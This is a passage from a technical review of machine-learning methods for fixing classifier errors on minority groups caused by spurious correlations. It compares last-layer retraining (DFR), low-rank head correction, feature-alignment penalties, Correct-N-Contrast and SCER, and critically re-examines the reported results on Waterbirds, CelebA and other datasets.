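The last experiment used two X-ray encoders from other research groups, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which had not been trained on this exact task. Separation and sensitivity were again correlated, with coefficients between 0.60 and 0.95. Scanner type and view were the most separated attributes. For these two, training on equal shares of each group instead of only one group raised average group accuracy by over two points with one encoder and over three with the other. Balancing by gender or race made little difference.

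This suggests that people collecting data should measure the separation first and focus on the attributes where it is largest. A small separation is a more reliable signal than a large one because it limits how much balance can matter. When the separation is large, balance may still have no effect, since one head may suit both groups, as in the four-cluster sketch.

The advice also concerns a different kind of balance from the one Waterbirds lacks. Alloula and colleagues change the number of pictures from each group but keep the label frequencies within each group fixed. In Waterbirds, this would mean having more pictures with water backgrounds but the same proportion of waterbirds among them. Breaking the spurious correlation requires changing that proportion, which the theorem rules out.

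### Geometry as a predictor of failure

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the way a network arranges familiar classes can predict its performance on new ones. The two most important measures are effective dimension and effective utility. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the examples of a class vary, with most weight given to the examples that matter for separating classes. Effective utility ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes more than is needed to separate them.

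The researchers first trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks fitted over 99% of the training images and had test accuracies between 88% and 95%. The researchers then froze the features and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Networks with higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 generally did better on CIFAR-100, while CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently.

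The larger test used 20 publicly available network designs, each with two sets of ImageNet-trained weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had clearly higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. This prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73.02%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37.22% of the time.

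The two percentages don't cover the same comparisons. The text mentions 15 designs with a clear prediction, but 126 comparisons on nine datasets means 14 designs, the number listed in the results. The 37.22% corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons, so it apparently includes all 20 designs. On the same 14 designs, ImageNet accuracy would be right about 32% of the time, which makes the geometry look even better.

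The measures look much less impressive when compared with always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, so their entire advantage of seven comparisons comes from the remaining one, WideResNet, where they correctly favoured the newer weights. Eight of the other 13 designs belong to the RegNet family, so the comparisons are also far from independent. The CIFAR experiments, which varied the training settings systematically, are better evidence that geometry has predictive value.

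Neither experiment tested minority groups. Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility reflect reliance on a few shortcut features, but recognizing new classes is a different problem from recognizing familiar classes in unusual surroundings. Their tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images are closer to the minority case, because the labels stay the same and the network keeps its original head. In those tests, the geometric measures lost their advantage, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

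## Experiments that retrain the head or reshape the features

Changing one part of a trained network while keeping the rest fixed tests whether attribute clusters cause minority errors or only accompany them, which a correlation between geometry and accuracy can't show. If a new head removes most minority errors while the features stay the same, the clusters alone did not cause those errors. The clusters do contribute if changing the features reduces minority errors for a head later fit to biased data.

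### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first asked whether networks that fail on minority birds have learned to recognize birds at all. They built versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each with ERM, and tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

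| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without minority examples recognized birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned the correlation from Waterbirds, yet it still scored 20 points lower on ordinary backgrounds. Some of the errors in the other rows may therefore come from distracting backgrounds rather than from the correlation.

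Pretraining could also have supplied the bird features. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious attribute. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the version, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. A new linear classifier fitted to the features on balanced data could still identify the bottom half well for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label 99% of the time, the new classifier did well on all three.

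Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the head as a remedy, fitting a logistic regression to group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images, so balancing the four groups leaves 532 images to fit a head with 2,048 input features. To limit overfitting, DFR penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and averages ten heads fitted to different balanced subsets.

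| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Average accuracy, ERM to DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% to 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% to 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% to 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% to 87.2% |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 41 points without changing the ERM features, so any clusters in those features remained. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the head weights the features. Hill and colleagues showed, however, that the gain depends on retraining the head with held-out data that is better balanced than the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reusing training images to retrain the head worked less well than using held-out images, as one would expect if the network had memorized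 some of the minority examples in its training set.

Retraining only the head can't do everything that retraining the whole network can. On images whose shape and texture suggest different objects, an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its head to pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

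### One boundary for four clusters

The background-dominated layout of the four-cluster sketch can reproduce the DFR result. The group centroids stay at (±1, ±3), but the examples are normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction. Within a class, the two backgrounds are therefore ten standard deviations apart. The head is fit by least squares to labels of +1 and −1, with classes of equal size.

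| Data used to fit the head | Weights (bird, background) | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average on 95% data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches 95% | (0.38, 0.18) | 99.99% | 27% | 96.3% |
| Background matches 50% | (0.74, 0) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On the biased data, the background coordinate helps make up for noise in the bird coordinate, so the head gives the background some weight. This weight is less than half the weight on the bird coordinate, but the background coordinate is three times as large. For a typical minority example, the background therefore contributes 0.54 toward the wrong class and the bird only 0.38 toward the right one.

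On the balanced data, the background carries no information about the label, so the head gives it no weight. The boundary is then a vertical line with two clusters on each side. The features are unchanged, but the minority's error rate has dropped from 73% to 5%. Average accuracy falls slightly, as it did with DFR, because the head no longer uses a cue that is usually right.

### Correcting the head along a few directions

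DFR needs group labels for the data on which it fits the new head. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation*, use the network's losses instead. Their method, LEIA (low-rank error informed adaptation), trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data and freezes all of it, including the head. It then uses the other 20% in three steps:

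1. Weight each example in proportion to exp(γ × loss). With cross-entropy loss and γ = 1, an example whose correct class got a probability of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one with 0.9.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the weighted features and keep its top *k* eigenvectors, the directions in which the heavily weighted examples vary most.
3. Learn a correction to the class scores that depends only on an example's position along those *k* directions.

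The corrected score is still a linear function of the original features, so LEIA in effect gives the classifier a new head that can differ from the old one in only a few directions. Suppose the head has weights (1, 3) in the background-dominated layout, and the misclassified minority examples receive nearly all of the example weight. Their centroids are (−1, 3) and (1, −3), so with *k* = 1 the correction can add only multiples of (1, −3) to the head's weights. Adding (1, −3) itself gives (2, 0), which ignores the background.

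Gourabathina and colleagues used a revised version of the method, called MARLA, to test whether limiting the directions helps. Without group labels, MARLA reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 82.0% when the correction could change the whole head and 69.1% for ERM. On chest X-rays, the figures were 75.3%, 56.4% and 41.7%. In a simulation where each of several minority groups needed its own direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only once *k* reached the number of minority groups. Directions from the unweighted covariance did not help at any *k*.

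These results strengthen the case for changing only the head, since they show that doing so doesn't always require group labels. But an example can also have a high loss because its label is wrong, in which case the method may select the wrong directions. Like DFR, the method can't recover information that the features lack.

### A fresh head on biased data

These repairs apply only to one particular head. The minority errors might return if someone fitted a new head to the same features using ordinary biased data. Deng and colleagues tested this on CelebA with ResNet-18 networks trained by several methods. They froze each network's features and fitted three new classifiers: a hair-colour head on the biased training data, a hair-colour head on group-balanced validation data, and a gender probe.

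The group DRO network reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy with its own head but only 40.7% with a fresh head fitted to biased data, hardly better than the 40.0% that a fresh head reached on ERM features. The gender probe was also about as accurate on both sets of features (92.5% and 93.2%), and so was the balanced head (81.3% and 83.3%). By all three tests, the group DRO features were similar to the ERM features. Group DRO's large advantage over ERM, whose own head reached 43.9%, therefore seems to come mostly from the head, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' diagnosis.

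The fall from 86.3% to 40.7% reflects class imbalance as well as reliance on gender, because the biased training data also contain few blond people of either gender. Suppose the features contained no gender information and the scores of blond and non-blond portraits formed two bell curves 2.5 standard deviations apart. A head fitted to equally large classes would classify 89% of each class correctly. If only 15% of the portraits were blond, as in CelebA, the most accurate threshold would classify just 71% of blond men and 71% of blond women correctly. Fitting a new head to data with balanced classes but unbalanced groups would separate the two causes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their biased and balanced heads also differ in how they were optimized.

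They then trained the networks again with a penalty on W-IBMI, which pulls together the centroids of men and women with the same hair colour. The penalty requires gender labels for the training images. In the table, LfF (Learning from Failure) and DebiAN use a second network to expose biases, and the DFR row is for the features that DFR fits its head to. Each cell gives the result without and then with the penalty, averaged over three runs.

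| Training method | Fresh biased head, worst group | Gender probe | Fresh balanced head, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 40.0% → 44.6% | 93.2% → 80.0% | 83.3% → 81.3% |
| LfF | 44.8% → 60.0% | 90.6% → 61.4% | 80.2% → 82.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 36.5% → 42.2% | 93.4% → 86.6% | 81.3% → 79.6% |
| DFR | 42.2% → 44.4% | 91.9% → 67.5% | 80.2% → 79.8% |
| DebiAN | 45.4% → 52.6% | 92.8% → 65.2% | 80.0% → 79.6% |
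| Group DRO | 40.7% → 64.1% | 92.5% → 72.2% | 81.3% → 84.4% |

Group DRO gained most, with a 23-point improvement for the fresh biased head. For the balanced head, the penalty made little difference with any method. Always guessing "woman" would be right for 58% of the training portraits, so if the test set is similar, the gender probe's fall to 72.2% cut its advantage over guessing by more than half.

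However, removing gender information did not reliably make the fresh head better. With the penalty, gender was harder to recover from the DFR features than from the group DRO features, but the fresh head did 20 points worse on the DFR features. DFR trains its features with ERM, so the DFR and ERM rows should nearly agree. They do without the penalty, but with it their probe accuracies differ by 12.5 points. Details such as the choice of checkpoint therefore seem to affect the probe about as much as the penalty does.

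### Mixed and negative results

The penalty also improved some networks with their own heads. For ERM, it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7% on UrbanCars and from 43.9% to 54.6% on CelebA. The comparison with ERM favors the penalty, because ERM uses no attribute labels. Group DRO does use them, and the penalty added 13.3 points to its accuracy on UrbanCars but only 1.7 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, DFR and Just Train Twice each gained 0.1 points. For group DRO with a ResNet-50 on CelebA, the penalty failed to reduce the centroid distance, which rose from 0.019 to 0.022.

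The effect on features mostly disappeared when training resumed. Deng and colleagues trained the finished CelebA networks for another 30 epochs with ERM on the biased data, without the penalty. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% for group DRO, and from 88.0% to 44.4% for the version that had been trained with the penalty. DFR was the exception, with a final accuracy of 63.5% for the network previously trained with the penalty and 43.7% for the one trained without it. But the standard deviation of the higher figure was 12.7 points, and the very similar ERM network reached only 42.6%, so that result needs replication.

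Deng and colleagues also tested the frozen features on a new task, recognizing smiles. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for group DRO and from 74.2% to 76.9% for ERM. It reduced worst-group accuracy for LfF, Just Train Twice and DebiAN by up to 3.4 points. For DFR features, worst-group accuracy rose slightly while overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.6%.

The penalty's clearest drawback was that aligning the centroids of men and women evidently removed information about attributes other than gender. On group DRO features, the penalty cut the accuracy of a probe for lipstick from 88.4% to 67.8%, and of one for heavy makeup from 85.5% to 70.2%. Both attributes are strongly correlated with gender in CelebA. Probes for some weakly correlated attributes also lost accuracy, depending on the training method, with drops of up to 13.2 points for an open mouth and up to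 9.9 for black hair.

### Correct-N-Contrast

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) reshapes the features without attribute labels for training. The method first trains a regularized ERM network and uses its predictions, or clusters of its features, as guesses at the spurious attribute. It then trains a second network with cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss of the same kind as PruSC's. The contrastive loss pulls together images of the same class with different guesses and pushes apart images of different classes with the same guess. On Waterbirds, it would pull a waterbird on land toward waterbirds on water and push it away from landbirds on land.

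The method rests on a link between alignment and worst-group error. The alignment loss of two groups in a class is the average distance between their features, taken over all pairs with one member from each group. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ *BC*₁ × (largest alignment loss in the class) + *C*₂√(8 log(*m*/δ)/*n*).

Both losses on the left are for new data from a single class. *B* limits the size of the head's weights, *C*₁ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the scores, and *C*₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has *m* groups, and the smallest has *n* training examples.

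Moving an example in feature space changes its scores by at most *B* times the distance moved, and its loss by at most *C*₁ times the change in scores. Averaging over all pairs shows that the mean losses of two groups differ by at most *BC*₁ times their alignment loss. This gives the first term, and the second term allows for the difference between training and new examples.

That allowance is large for rare groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, with δ = 5%, it is 0.73*C*₂, so the gap could be almost three quarters of the largest possible loss even with perfect alignment. The proof derives this term from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a network chosen independently of the examples. A trained network has learned from those examples and may have memorized them, so the true gap could be even larger.

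Alignment loss is at best an upper limit on the gap in loss between groups. The actual gap can be far below that limit, because a head that ignores the background can give two groups the same loss even when their features are far apart. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. If a network mapped every picture to the same point, the alignment loss would be zero but the classifier would be useless, so the method also pushes the classes apart.

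Zhang and colleagues report these results, again for the worst group:

| Dataset | ERM | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class Coloured MNIST | 0.0% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 68.9% | 69.8% |

The method nearly matched group DRO without the training labels that group DRO uses, although average accuracy on CivilComments dropped from 92.1% to 81.7%. When given the true attribute labels, it reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 89.2% on CelebA, 0.2 and 0.3 points above group DRO. Aligning the features therefore added very little when both methods used the same labels.

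The ERM network's guesses matched the background on 94.7% of Waterbirds images, but the bird labels alone would match it about as often, so this is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the guesses are accurate. On CelebA, the guesses matched gender on 84.0% of images. This result is more informative because hair colour predicts gender much less reliably than bird type predicts background.

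The evidence that alignment drives worst-group accuracy is weaker than the accuracy gains. On Coloured MNIST, alignment became worse and accuracy fell as the researchers strengthened the correlation between colour and digit, but the stronger correlation could have caused both. Their comparison of four ways to choose the contrasted images on Waterbirds holds the data fixed:

| Images that the loss pushes apart | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about the background |
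|---|---|---|---|
| Different class and same guess | 88.5% | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| Same guess | 86.1% | 0.667 | 0.016 |
| Different class | 82.2% | 0.622 | 0.160 |
| Different class, with guesses ignored throughout | 62.3% | 0.693 | 0.484 |

The second row has worse alignment than the third but higher accuracy. The first and last rows differ by only 13% in alignment loss but by 26 points in accuracy. Ranking the four versions by estimated information about the background gives the correct order here, but puts two of them in the wrong order on CelebA.

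### Core and spurious directions

A distance between groups affects classification only if it changes the classifier's score. The analysis in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (SCER; Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes this into account. It defines a spurious direction as the average difference between centroids of groups in the same class, and a core direction as the average difference between centroids of groups with the same attribute but different classes.

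Let *S* be the change in score when an example moves along the whole spurious difference, and *C* the change along the core difference, both divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. Theorem 1 then gives

minority error = Φ(½(*S* − *C*)) and majority error = Φ(−½(*S* + *C*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If *S* is positive, the minority does worse, and if *S* exceeds *C*, the head gets more than half of it wrong.

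These formulas describe the least-squares example exactly. The head fitted to biased data has *S* = 4.25 and *C* = 3.02, so its minority error is Φ(0.62), or 73%. The balanced head has *S* = 0 and *C* = 3.33, so its error is 5% in every group. *S* combines the distance between the groups with the weight the head gives to that distance, and reducing either to zero would have the same effect on the minority.

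The derivation makes three strong assumptions: every group is Gaussian with the same covariance, the background shifts both classes by the same amount, and minority groups are almost absent from training. The third is needed only to work out which head ERM would find. The two error formulas hold at any group sizes for any linear head whose boundary passes midway between the four centroids. Park and colleagues support equal covariance partly by appeal to neural collapse, but Hill and colleagues' NC1 measurements and LaBonte and colleagues' eigenvalues both cast doubt on it.

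SCER adds two terms to the group DRO loss, one that penalizes *S* and one that rewards *C*. In the published formula, each term averages the signed correlations between the direction and all the class weight vectors. With two classes, cross-entropy training moves the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so they tend to point in opposite directions and their correlations nearly cancel. The terms should therefore have little influence on the predictions. Either the code handles the signs differently from the formula, or some of the improvement comes from something else.

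Worst-group accuracy did improve on every dataset that Park and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| CivilComments | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, 95% correlation | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Coloured MNIST, 99% correlation | 38.7% | 56.0% |

The large gain on Waterbirds depends on a weak baseline, since other papers report around 90% for group DRO on that dataset. The gain at 99% correlation is more convincing. SCER also beat group DRO, 59.6% to 44.1%, when one minority group was missing from training. At 95% correlation, either term alone gave 71.6%. Replacing the covariance-based norm with ordinary length gave 70.0%, slightly below group DRO alone.

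SCER trains the features and the head together, so its results can't show which change reduced the minority errors. Fitting new heads to SCER's features, as Deng and colleagues did with theirs, would help distinguish their effects.

### Choosing which part to change

For a single classifier with a fixed task, a new head is usually the better choice. DFR's 92.9% on Waterbirds matches or beats both methods that reshape the features, and its 88.3% on CelebA is close to Correct-N-Contrast's 88.8% and three points below SCER's. The new head takes minutes to fit and leaves the information in the features intact. It requires balanced data, or errors that point to the right directions, and it works only if the extractor has learned the core feature. When cars and trucks were paired with a perfectly predictive digit, the extractor hadn't learned that feature, and only training it further could help.

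The case for changing the features is strongest when an organization publishes an extractor and can't control how others use it. Heads fitted to biased data can easily go wrong when the attribute clusters are well separated, and the group DRO result on CelebA suggests that moving the clusters together can reduce the damage. The protection is only partial, since the best fresh biased head reached 64.1%, while a balanced head on ordinary ERM features reached 83.3%. Users who can collect a small balanced dataset would therefore gain more from doing so than from using a reshaped extractor. Users who retrain the whole network may lose the protection within 30 epochs.

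A publisher also has to guess which attributes later tasks will need. Gender is irrelevant to classifying hair colour, but the features that encode it also help to detect lipstick. Losing such features could be more serious in medicine, as in Alloula and colleagues' experiment with frontal and lateral X-rays. If the head instead gives an attribute no weight for one task, the features still contain it for later tasks.
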